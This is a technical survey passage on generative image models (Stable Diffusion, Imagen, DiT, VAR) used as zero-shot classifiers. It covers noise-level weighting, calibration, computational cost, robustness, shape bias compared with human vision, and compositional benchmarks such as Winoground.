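Some noise levels are more useful for classification than others. Li and colleagues tested one level at a time on Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs labelled by breed, and accuracy was highest near the middle, at around t = 500. At the highest levels, hardly any of the picture is left to compare with the label, and at the lowest, the picture is so clear that the label adds little. Clark and Jaini saw a similar effect in Imagen, which generates a 64 × 64 pixel picture and then enlarges it with two further networks. The enlarging networks were poor classifiers because they relied on the small picture and made little use of the caption.

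However, as the number of samples grew, noise levels spaced evenly over the whole range gave better accuracy than repeated tests at or near the middle level, t = 500. Li and colleagues suspect that using only a few levels biases the estimate of the ELBO. *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (2025) adds that the spread should match the one used in training. Even sampling was enough for models trained that way, but a model trained on some noise levels more often than others needed the same uneven sampling.

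Another option is to keep all the levels and weight them differently. Clark and Jaini measured the error in the predicted clean image instead of the predicted noise. The two are related by

‖ε − ε̂‖² = (signal-to-noise ratio) × ‖x − x̂‖²

where the hats mark predictions. They divided the noise levels into 20 groups and used labelled images to learn the weights that gave the best accuracy. A classifier that needs labels is not zero-shot, so they then looked for a simple formula that resembled the weights learned on CIFAR-100, and used it everywhere else. They chose w_t = exp(−7t), with t running from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. This seems to favour clean images, but the formula applies to the image error. In terms of the noise error, it gives almost clean images less weight than equal weighting does.

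Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, also shifted weight away from the cleanest images. They found the noise level at which one class becomes statistically indistinguishable from another, and ignored all higher levels. This raised Stable Diffusion's accuracy on ImageNet from 55.0% to 57.9%. Weighting the remaining levels by the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio raised it to 64.2%, and skipping the lowest noise levels raised it to 65.3%. Finding the cut-off requires labelled images, so the improvement is not purely zero-shot.

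### Why the true bound classifies worse

Li and colleagues used DiT to test how much the weights matter. Its network predicts the noise, which it learns with equal weights, and a variance for each step, which it learns with the true variational bound. The same images can therefore be classified with either score. The equally weighted error classified 79.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and the true bound 74.0%. Adding the two scores gave 79.0%, probably because the bound is so much smaller that it hardly affects the sum. At a lower resolution the accuracies were 77.5% and 71.6%, and the equally weighted error was also more accurate on three other test sets.

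The equally weighted error classifies more accurately than the true bound, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a generative classifier works because it has good likelihoods. If accuracy depended on estimating log p(x|y) as closely as possible, the bound should have been more accurate, because it can never exceed the model's log-likelihood and the equally weighted error has no such guarantee.

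At least two explanations are plausible. The network learned to predict noise under equal weights, so it may perform best when tested the same way. Alternatively, the true bound may put too much weight on fine detail, where small errors can outweigh the evidence for a label. The ablation can't distinguish between them, but the results of Clark and Jaini and of Ramachandran and colleagues favour the second, since both groups improved on equal weights by giving less weight to images with little added noise.

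Shi and Titsias gave a theoretical defence of reweighted errors by proving that they equal a weighted sum of several variational bounds, plus a constant. Each bound belongs to a slightly different model, in which ideal steps replace the network's own steps at the lowest noise levels. This helps explain why equal weights work well in training, but it does not fully justify them in classification. The constant depends on the true distribution of clean images given noisy ones. It can be ignored in training because the network does not affect that distribution, but the label can, so the constant may differ between "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees".

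The theory calls for measuring the error with squared differences, but Li and colleagues found that absolute differences worked better for Stable Diffusion on about half of their datasets. With absolute differences, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 61.4% to 59.6% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues could not explain the improvements, since absolute differences appear in neither the ELBO nor the model's training. They chose between the two measures separately for each dataset, so the method is not quite zero-shot.

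### From errors to probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. To get a posterior from a diffusion classifier, Li and colleagues assumed that all labels are equally common and put the average errors into Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = exp(−average error for y) / Σ exp(−average error for each label)

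There is little reason to expect these probabilities to be calibrated. The label depends only on which error is smallest, but the posterior also depends on the scale of the errors, which the approximation changes. In the invented example, the average errors differ by 0.003, which gives "Great Pyrenees" a posterior of 0.501. But the ELBO sums over about 1,000 noise levels instead of averaging over them, and multiplying the difference by 1,000 raises the posterior to 0.95. If the errors were also averages over the 16,384 numbers in the compressed image, replacing that average with a sum would make the posterior almost exactly 1. The label is the same in every case, so accuracy can't show which probability is right.

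Even with the scale corrected, the weights would not be those of the ELBO, and the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood might still differ from label to label. One could fit a scaling factor to labelled images, as people do for discriminative classifiers, but the confidence would then depend on those labels as well as the likelihoods.

When Wang and Chen (2025) tried to train part of a diffusion classifier in *Noise Matters*, the scores for different labels were so close together that they provided almost no training signal. Wang and Chen solved this by subtracting the mean score over the labels and dividing by the standard deviation. This works for training, but the resulting probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. With only two labels, the adjusted scores are always +1 and −1, so the winning label gets a probability of 0.88 regardless of how far apart the original scores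 were.

### Bringing down the cost

A diffusion classifier has to run the network once for every label and every noise sample. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 1,000 samples each, that would be a million runs per image. Li and colleagues reduced this by dropping unlikely labels in stages:

| Stage | Labels still in play | Total samples per label by the end | Network runs in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
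| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

This comes to 100,000 runs, a tenth of the full number. Classifying one ImageNet picture still took about 1,000 seconds on an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A picture from Pets, which has far fewer classes, took 18 seconds. Clark and Jaini dropped labels one at a time instead. After at least 20 samples, they used a statistical test for paired data to remove any label whose errors were significantly higher than those of the lowest-error label. On CIFAR-100, this cut the number of samples by a further factor of 8 to 10.

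A discriminative model can produce the shortlist much faster. Li and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to select 20 labels, and the diffusion classifier then picked one of them. The time per ImageNet picture fell to 150 seconds, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. Because this accuracy depended partly on CLIP, they left the shortcut out of their main results, which were meant to show what the diffusion model had learned.

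Shanbhag and colleagues avoided the second model by arranging the labels in a tree. Their classifier first compares broad categories such as "animal", then searches only the most promising ones. This cut the time per picture from 1,600 seconds to 980 on their hardware, with top-1 accuracy almost unchanged at 64.9%. A more aggressive version took 650 seconds and scored 63.2%. The share of pictures with the correct label in the top five fell further, from 89.7% with the full search to 86.3% with either version of the tree, because the classifier can't recover a label after discarding its branch.

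Each run of the network can also be made to use less computation, but methods designed to do this for image generation can make classification less accurate. *BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Stable Diffusion with the Pets photographs. One popular method, which merges similar patches of the image inside the network, cut computation by about 10% but lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.0%. The paper's own method, designed to preserve more of the edges and texture, cut computation by 14% and kept accuracy at 79.9%. Evidently, a loss of detail that barely affects the quality of generated pictures can remove the features that distinguish one breed from another.

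Wang and Chen tried to reduce the number of noise samples by learning which noise to use. They reasoned that noise hides parts of the picture and the labels help the diffusion model fill them in, so the most useful noise should hide the parts that distinguish the classes. They learned one noise pattern for a whole dataset, along with a small network that adjusts the pattern for each image. They trained both on a few labelled pictures per class and kept the diffusion model fixed. The table shows their results on ImageNet at a single noise level, t = 500.

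| Noise | Accuracy | Hours on 32 graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 17.3% | 30.6 |
| Five random samples | 25.9% | 153.0 |
| One learned sample, 4 labelled pictures per class | 26.3% | 32.2 |
| One learned sample, 16 labelled pictures per class | 29.1% | 37.0 |

One learned noise sample was as good as five random ones and took about a fifth of the computation. The learned noise also adapted to the task, becoming coarser when the classes differed mainly in shape and finer when they differed in texture. Noise learned on ImageNet beat five random samples on six of eight other datasets, so it was also useful for images outside the dataset it was learned on.

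Even so, 29.1% is less than half of what Li and colleagues achieved with many samples over many noise levels, so learned noise improves classifiers that use very little compute but is not yet a substitute for the full method. The score also no longer estimates the ELBO, which is an average over random noise, because the learned noise is chosen to separate the classes. As a diffusion classifier gains more from such training, its accuracy becomes weaker evidence about the likelihoods that the original model learned.

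### A classifier with exact token likelihoods

The largest reduction in computation came from using a different kind of generative model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, October 2025) builds a classifier on a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents a picture as 680 tokens in a series of grids from coarse to fine and predicts each grid from the coarser ones before it. As in other autoregressive models, the log-probabilities add up to an exact log-likelihood for the tokens, so the classifier needs only one run of the network per label and no noise samples.

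The exact likelihood was not a very good score on its own. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the plain VAR classifier classified 83.3% of images correctly, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier built on DiT. One problem was that the tokens are unstable. When Chen and colleagues slightly disturbed the features that the model turns into tokens, 69% of the tokens changed, although the picture looked almost the same. They therefore added up the likelihoods of several disturbed copies, which raised accuracy to 88.3% with ten copies.

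They also fine-tuned the model to raise each training picture's likelihood under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one. This is meant to keep the model from neglecting the label, a weakness Fetaya and colleagues found in normalizing flows. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy to 88.7%, but it teaches the model to tell labels apart, so the result no longer comes purely from generative training.

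To save time, the final version narrows the labels to ten using the coarse grids, then to three using all 680 tokens, and chooses among those three using three disturbed copies. The first five grids contain only 55 tokens, but coarse grids are often enough to rule out very different classes, such as a hen when the picture shows a fish. The table compares this version with the other classifiers, including ResNet-50, an ordinary discriminative network. All of them were trained on ImageNet photographs.

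| Classifier | ImageNet-100 | Sketches of ImageNet objects | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier (DiT) | 90.3% | 53.7% | 415,056 |
| VAR, plain | 83.3% | 36.0% | 14,105 |
| VAR, final version | 89.3% | 34.0% | 4,649 |

The final version needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier and is a percentage point less accurate. It still needs over 1,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50, which is more accurate. A faster image generator is not necessarily a better classifier. Chen and colleagues also tested MeanFlow, a relative of diffusion models that can generate a picture in one step. With 25 samples per label, MeanFlow scored 50.3% and DiT scored 86.3%.

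Exact token likelihoods also make it possible to see where a label gets its support. For each token, Chen and colleagues computed

log [ p(token | coarser grids, y) / p(token | coarser grids) ]

which is positive where the label makes the token more probable. This takes two runs of the network, one with the label and one without. For a photograph of a little blue heron, the resulting map picks out the regions that favour "little blue heron", and subtracting the map for "goose" shows why the heron won. Added up over all the tokens, the difference between the two maps is exactly the gap between the two log-likelihoods, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the plain classifier's decision.

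The maps were tested by removing or restoring tokens in order of importance and measuring how the probability of the correct label changed. On the fine-tuned model, the maps did slightly better than LIME, a standard method that explains a classifier by altering its inputs. LIME did better on the model without fine-tuning, so an exact decomposition of the score does not seem to guarantee the most useful explanation.

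A generative classifier can also learn new classes without forgetting old ones, because it can use a separate model for each group of classes. In a small test, Chen and colleagues taught classifiers five ImageNet classes and then another five. Afterward, ResNet-50 had 0% accuracy on the first five, while the VAR classifier had 72.4% on the first five and 82.4% on the second.

On the sketches, the diffusion classifier outperformed ResNet-50 by 8 points, but the final VAR classifier scored more than 11 points below ResNet-50. If robustness to a change of style came from modelling p(x|y), the VAR classifier should have been robust too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise.

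## How accurate are these classifiers, and do they err as people do?

In 2023, Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a zero-shot classifier, and it labelled 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They compared it with two versions of the caption-matching model CLIP, which is not generative. CLIP ResNet-50 scored 58.2%, and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a much larger version, scored 76.8%. They tested the diffusion classifier on only 2,000 ImageNet photographs because it is slow, so its score has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

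Stable Diffusion's training data may have put it at a disadvantage. Its developers kept only images of at least 512 × 512 pixels that automatic filters rated as attractive and safe for work. Li and colleagues calculated what share of each test set would have met these criteria.

| Test set | Would pass the filter | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.4% | 26.4% | 19.3% | 42.3% |
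| Food | 56.3% | 77.7% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| ObjectNet | 20.2% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| Pets | 0.9% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Flowers | 0.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 79.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.0% | 95.4% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

Li and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion would classify better if its developers had filtered its training images less. But most ImageNet pictures fail only because they are too small, and 82.5% would pass the other two filters. OpenCLIP leads Stable Diffusion by at least 15 points on the four test sets where the most images would pass, and by under 14 on the other four. This comparison is weak evidence because the test sets differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the filter caused the gap.

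The denoising errors were a good way to measure what Stable Diffusion had learned. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on features from the middle of the network, using all of each dataset's labelled pictures. The zero-shot method, which uses the denoising errors, beat it on six of the eight test sets. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, the zero-shot method scored 43.4% and the trained classifier 10.2%.

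Clark and Jaini found that accuracy depends heavily on image size. Imagen, which they ran on 64 × 64 pixel images, scored 62.7% on ImageNet. A large CLIP model scored 75.1% on larger images, but only 63.4%, about the same as Imagen, when they first shrank the images to Imagen's size. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, Imagen scored 84.3% and CLIP scored 68.6%.

### Progress since 2023

Zero-shot accuracy has improved only slightly. In 2025, the reweighting method of Ramachandran and colleagues brought Stable Diffusion to 65.3% on ImageNet with some help from labelled images, still 11 points below OpenCLIP's 2023 score. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion by rewarding unusual pictures, which requires captions but no new images. This method raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.0 by about 1.2 points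 on a reduced ImageNet and about 2 points on damaged CIFAR-10 images, but lowered it slightly on ordinary CIFAR-10.

Some newer image generators are much worse classifiers. Liu and colleagues tried the standard method on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, and it did only marginally better than random guessing. FLUX predicts a velocity, roughly the direction from noise to picture, so they had to convert its outputs into noise predictions, which may partly explain the poor result. But Sudakov and colleagues did the same conversion with SiT, a velocity model trained on ImageNet, and still got 69.7% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for DiT, which predicts noise directly.

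### Models trained only on ImageNet

Stable Diffusion and CLIP were trained on different collections of captioned pictures, so comparing them partly compares their training data. DiT was trained only on ImageNet, so Li and colleagues could compare it with seven discriminative networks trained on the same data, including several vision transformers (ViTs), a common type of image network.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | Diffusion classifier (DiT) |
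|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| ObjectNet | 36.4% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 33.9% |

ViT-B/16 was the most accurate discriminative network on all four test sets. The diffusion classifier came within about two percentage points of it on ImageNet and beat it by more than nine on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs.

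An earlier survey of hundreds of discriminative models makes the ImageNet-A result more striking. In that survey, a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on other test sets very closely, and no model trained only on ImageNet did much better than predicted. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds this prediction. Li and colleagues put the diffusion classifier's effective robustness on ImageNet-A at 15 to 25 percentage points.

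But they found no such gain on ImageNetV2, a newer set of similar photographs, or on ObjectNet, where the diffusion classifier did worse than ResNet-50. They also point out that the makers of ImageNet-A chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which is why ResNet-50 scores 0.0%. Other discriminative networks probably make many of the same mistakes, while a diffusion classifier makes different ones, so the selection may have favoured it. A collection of photographs that DiT had misclassified might well have made the discriminative networks look robust instead. DiT's score also fell from 30.2% with pictures of 512 × 512 pixels to 20.0% at 256 × 256, slightly below ViT-B/16's. Li and colleagues have since measured effective robustness on datasets that have known spurious features but not ImageNet-A's selection problem.

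In 2026, Sudakov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger discriminative model, DINOv2. DINOv2 learns features from unlabeled pictures, and a simple classifier then learns to predict labels from those features. All the models in the next table were trained on ImageNet alone, at 256 × 256 pixels. The last column shows the paper's own classifier, an autoregressive model that can predict the pieces of a picture in any order.

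| Test images | DINOv2 | DiT | Any-order autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.7% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 48.6% | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| Sketches | 35.4% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| Added noise | 50.0% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| JPEG compression | 75.4% | 66.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 34.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |

DiT no longer has an advantage on ImageNet-A, where it scored less than half as much as DINOv2 and slightly less than an ordinary supervised vision transformer (16.6%). The autoregressive classifier is more impressive, almost matching DINOv2 on ImageNet and beating it by a wide margin on renditions, sketches and noise. Not every autoregressive model does this well. The visual autoregressive classifier of Chen and colleagues scored 71.9% on ImageNet in the same comparison.

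Much of the gain came from averaging over different orders. In a smaller version of the model, accuracy rose from 67.0% with one random order to 76.9% with 20. With one order, the evidence for the label came from a few parts of the object, while with 20 it covered most of the object's shape. Averaging the probabilities estimates the likelihood itself, while averaging their logarithms gives only a lower bound. Sudakov and colleagues found that the lower bound classified far better, perhaps because the model was trained on it. Similarly, DiT classified better with its equally weighted error than with its true bound, although the true bound is the better estimate of the likelihood.

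### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, therefore compared the mistakes of generative classifiers with those of people. They tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and the autoregressive text-to-image model Parti on 17 datasets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred or rotated photographs. They also compared these models with 52 discriminative models, CLIP, and the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer ViT-22B. The human data came from 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories.

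One of the 17 datasets combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A classifier's shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

where "cat" would be a shape answer and "elephant" a texture answer. Any other answer, such as "car", does not count.

The other main measure, error consistency, comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. It tests whether a model and a person tend to get the same images right and the same images wrong:

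κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person is right on 72% of the images and a model on 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 50.4% of the images and both wrong on 8.4%, so they would agree on 58.8%. If they actually agree on 72%, κ is (0.72 − 0.588)/(1 − 0.588), or 0.32. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, when both are equally accurate, as the share of images on which the model would have to copy the person's result if its other results were independent.

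| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
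| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People's shape bias averages 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%. All three generative classifiers are in that range, while most discriminative models rely more on texture than shape. The comparison with CLIP depends on the captions. CLIP's shape bias is 57% when it averages over 80 captions per label, but 80% when it uses a single caption, as the generative models did.

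A classifier can also have a high shape bias without usually recognising the shape. When Clark and Jaini tested Imagen on the same kind of images, it named the correct shape 84.4% of the time. Together with its shape bias of 99%, this suggests that it chose the texture for about 1% of the images and neither for about 15%.

The results for error consistency are less clear. Imagen had the highest score, but Stable Diffusion and Parti did no better than CLIP. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 52 discriminative models on this benchmark, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Imagen's lead of 0.03 over CLIP could therefore be due to chance. The gap between models and people is real, however, because people's mistakes are more like each other's than like any of those models'. When Jaini and colleagues ranked the models on a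 combination of three measures of human-like behaviour, a version of ViT-22B came first and Imagen second.

All three generative classifiers were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog when the caption asked for one, so the weakness seems to lie in the models and not just in the classification method. Imagen also did badly on high-pass images, which keep fine edges and remove the broad areas of light and dark. Jaini and colleagues attribute this to the weights they gave to the different noise levels. Another likely cause is that they shrank every picture to 64 × 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes much of the fine detail in a high-pass image.

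Jaini and colleagues also tested four pictures that people can see in more than one way, including the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. They gave each model the drawing and asked it to reconstruct "an image of a duck" or "an image of a rabbit". Imagen, Stable Diffusion and another image generator, Muse, drew the requested animal where people see it and in the same pose. They take this as a sign that the models understand the illusions. But the test used only four pictures and didn't measure how well the models did, and some of the pictures are famous enough that they were probably in the training data. Muse was also no better than chance as a classifier, even on undistorted photographs, so a model can evidently pass this test even if its classification scores don't identify ordinary objects.

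### Can noise explain the shape bias?

Texture is mostly fine detail, and noise hides fine detail first. Jaini and colleagues therefore suspected that diffusion models favour shape because they learn from noisy pictures. Across all the models they tested, performance on blurred pictures had a correlation of 0.59 with shape bias.

To test the idea directly, they trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test pictures. They concluded that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor in shape bias. However, adding noise to the test pictures also cut accuracy on altered images from 57% to 43%. Error consistency, which measures how closely the network's mistakes match people's, fell to 0.18, below that of the original ResNet-50.

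The noise can't be the whole explanation either. Parti is an autoregressive model that never learned to remove noise, yet its shape bias is 92%. Generative training itself could explain this, but Parti also differs from the discriminative models in its size, training data and use of captions. Jaini and colleagues also tested two models that generate captions for pictures. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than the three text-to-image models. This only weakly supports the generative explanation, because a captioning model learns how probable a text is given a picture, and in this respect it is more like a discriminative classifier than a generative one.

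### Blurring the picture for a discriminative model

In the main rebuttal, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen had received much smaller pictures than the discriminative models. Shrinking a picture blurs it, so Imagen may have favoured shape because much of the texture was missing. They tested this by shrinking or blurring the pictures given to OpenCLIP, without retraining the model.

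| | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

With blurred pictures, the discriminative model OpenCLIP had the same average shape bias and accuracy as people, and its mistakes were more like people's than Imagen's were. Blurring raised shape bias and error consistency in almost every model tested. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% this way, slightly more than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise.

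Wolff and colleagues propose that blurring works because it imitates human vision. When a picture appears for only a fifth of a second, people are much less sensitive to fine detail. A filter based on measurements of this sensitivity gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur gave.

Some of the improvement may come from how error consistency is calculated. A model that makes no mistakes has none in common with people, so its error consistency is 0, and high scores are possible only when a model is about as accurate as people. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues also used the benchmark to choose the strength of the blur, which may make the 0.37 slightly too high. The result for shrunken pictures doesn't have that problem, because the 64 × 64 size came from Imagen. They calculated that the highest possible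 score is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, so even the best models are far from the limit.

These experiments show that a model doesn't need generative training to make mistakes like a person's, at least by these measures. But they explain Imagen's results better than those of the other two generative models. Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92%, even though they received larger pictures (512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels) than discriminative models usually get (224 × 224). Both models compress the picture before they process it, which might remove some texture, but Wolff and colleagues tested only changes to the input of discriminative models.

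### Changing only the training objective

All the comparisons so far involve models that differ in many ways at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the network and the data the same and changed only what the network learned to do. They used joint energy-based models, in which a single network models both the labels and the pictures. For a picture x, the network gives each label y a score f_y(x), from which

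p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ exp(f_k(x))

p(x) = Σ exp(f_k(x)) / Z

where both sums run over all the labels k, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1. Training can raise the probability of the correct label, the probability of the picture, or some mixture of the two. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions with a generative weight α between 0, for labels only, and 1, for pictures only.

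Shape bias rose steadily with α, to almost 70% in the best mixed models. Adjusting pictures with conflicting shape and texture in small steps, to make them more probable under the model, increased shape bias further when α was at least 0.3 and had almost no effect when α was 0. Because the network, its size and its data stayed the same, these results are the best evidence that generative training itself can produce a density that favours shape.

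More generative training did not always make the models more like people, though. In all six tests, the most human-like model was trained with a mixture of generative and discriminative learning. The tests included error consistency, judgments of how glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture matter most for recognising the object. The best α was 0.3 for the important parts of a picture, 0.8 for matching how often people disagree about an ambiguous image, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for most of the others. An earlier study had attributed more human-like gloss judgments to generative learning, but here the purely discriminative model's judgments were more human-like than the purely generative one's. The earlier result may have come from differences between the networks.

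It would be a mistake to conclude that generative classifiers are worse than mixtures. The version with α = 1 learns p(x) without any labels, so it is not a generative classifier at all. One that learns p(x|y) is itself a kind of mixture, because

log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

and raising the left-hand side means raising the sum on the right. What differs is the balance. In ordinary generative training, the label is worth only a few bits out of thousands, as Fetaya and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. Chang Ortega and colleagues rescaled the two parts so that they had a similar influence on training. Their results therefore suggest that generative classifiers might become more human-like if training put more weight on the labels.

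A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee that a classifier bases its label on the right object. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which uses the same text encoder, on pictures from 20 ImageNet classes. They kept the object and replaced the background, sometimes with one whose colours or textures clashed with the object. The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP. This is consistent with how the score works, since the denoising error is summed over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

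## If a model can draw a concept, can it recognise it?

Most of the tests so far used labels that name a single object. A longer caption, such as "two red cubes to the left of a blue ball", also specifies how many objects there are, where they are and what colour each one is. Matching a property to the right object is called attribute binding, and a model can fail at it even if it recognises every object in a scene. For example, "a blue cube and a red ball" has the same words as the correct caption for a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, but the colours are swapped.

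Image generators still make mistakes of this kind. *ELDiff* (2026) reports how Qwen-Image, a recent generator, scored on a test of how well pictures match their captions. It got 99 out of 100 for drawing the right objects, 84 for their attributes, 68 for their number, 61 for their positions and 37.5 for verbs. A diffusion classifier uses the same network to recognise pictures as to draw them, so it can show whether the ability to draw a concept comes with the ability to recognise it.

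### Same words, different pictures

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, introduced a test of 400 hand-made examples. Each example has two pictures and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". If s(C, I) is the model's score for caption C with picture I, the model passes an example when

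s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)

so it has to choose the right caption for both pictures. A model that ignores word order gives the two captions equal scores and cannot pass. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, and people pass 89.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues ran the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, using the denoising error as the score (lower is better), and on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14.

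| What the captions swap | Examples | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 141 | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Relations | 233 | 29.2% | 26.6% |
| Both | 26 | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| All examples | 400 | 38.5% | 33.0% |

The two models use the same text encoder, so Li and colleagues attribute the diffusion classifier's lead to a better connection between words and pictures. But the lead is only 22 examples out of 400. On relations, which make up more than half of the test, the diffusion classifier scored 29.2%, close enough to chance (25%) that it may have been guessing. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) later reran the test in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* and got 36% for the same diffusion model and 34% for the same version of OpenCLIP.

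### Choosing a picture for a caption

Winoground also has an image score, for which the model has to choose the right picture for each caption. Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* that Stable Diffusion 2.1 chose the right captions in 37.5% of the examples, compared with 30.25% for a smaller OpenCLIP model. It chose the right pictures in only 0.25%, or one example out of 400.

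The reason is that some pictures are easier to denoise than others. A plain wall has a lower error than a crowded street under almost any caption, so the same picture wins for both captions and the model fails the example. Krojer and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the error that the model makes with no caption at all. In terms of likelihoods, the new score is

log p(x|w) − log p(x) = log p(w|x) − log p(w)

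where x is the picture and w the caption. For a fixed caption, log p(w) is the same for every picture, so the score ranks pictures by how probable they make the caption. The correction makes no difference when the model is choosing between captions for one picture, because log p(x) is then the same for each.

With the correction, accuracy at picking the right photograph from ten similar ones rose from 11.1%, about chance, to 61.5%. OpenCLIP scored 79.9%. On Winoground, the image score rose to 10.2%, still below chance, as was OpenCLIP's 11.25%.

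Winoground may also overstate how well the diffusion classifier handles word order. In another test by Krojer and colleagues, the model has to pick a photograph's real caption from among versions with the words rearranged. On one set of photographs, where chance was 20%, the diffusion classifier scored 23.5%, OpenCLIP scored 30.8%, and an older CLIP model scored 52.0%.

### Ten benchmarks instead of one

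Jeong and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium) against five CLIP and OpenCLIP models. The table shows some of the results. "Best CLIP" is the highest score among the five CLIP and OpenCLIP models on each task.

| Task | Best CLIP | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching colours to simple shapes (CLEVR) | 53% | 63% | 81% | 57% |
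| Attributes of several objects (COLA) | 44% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Spatial relations (VisMin) | 9% | 19% | 13% | 44% |
| Relative position (SPEC) | 30% | 30% | 29% | 43% |
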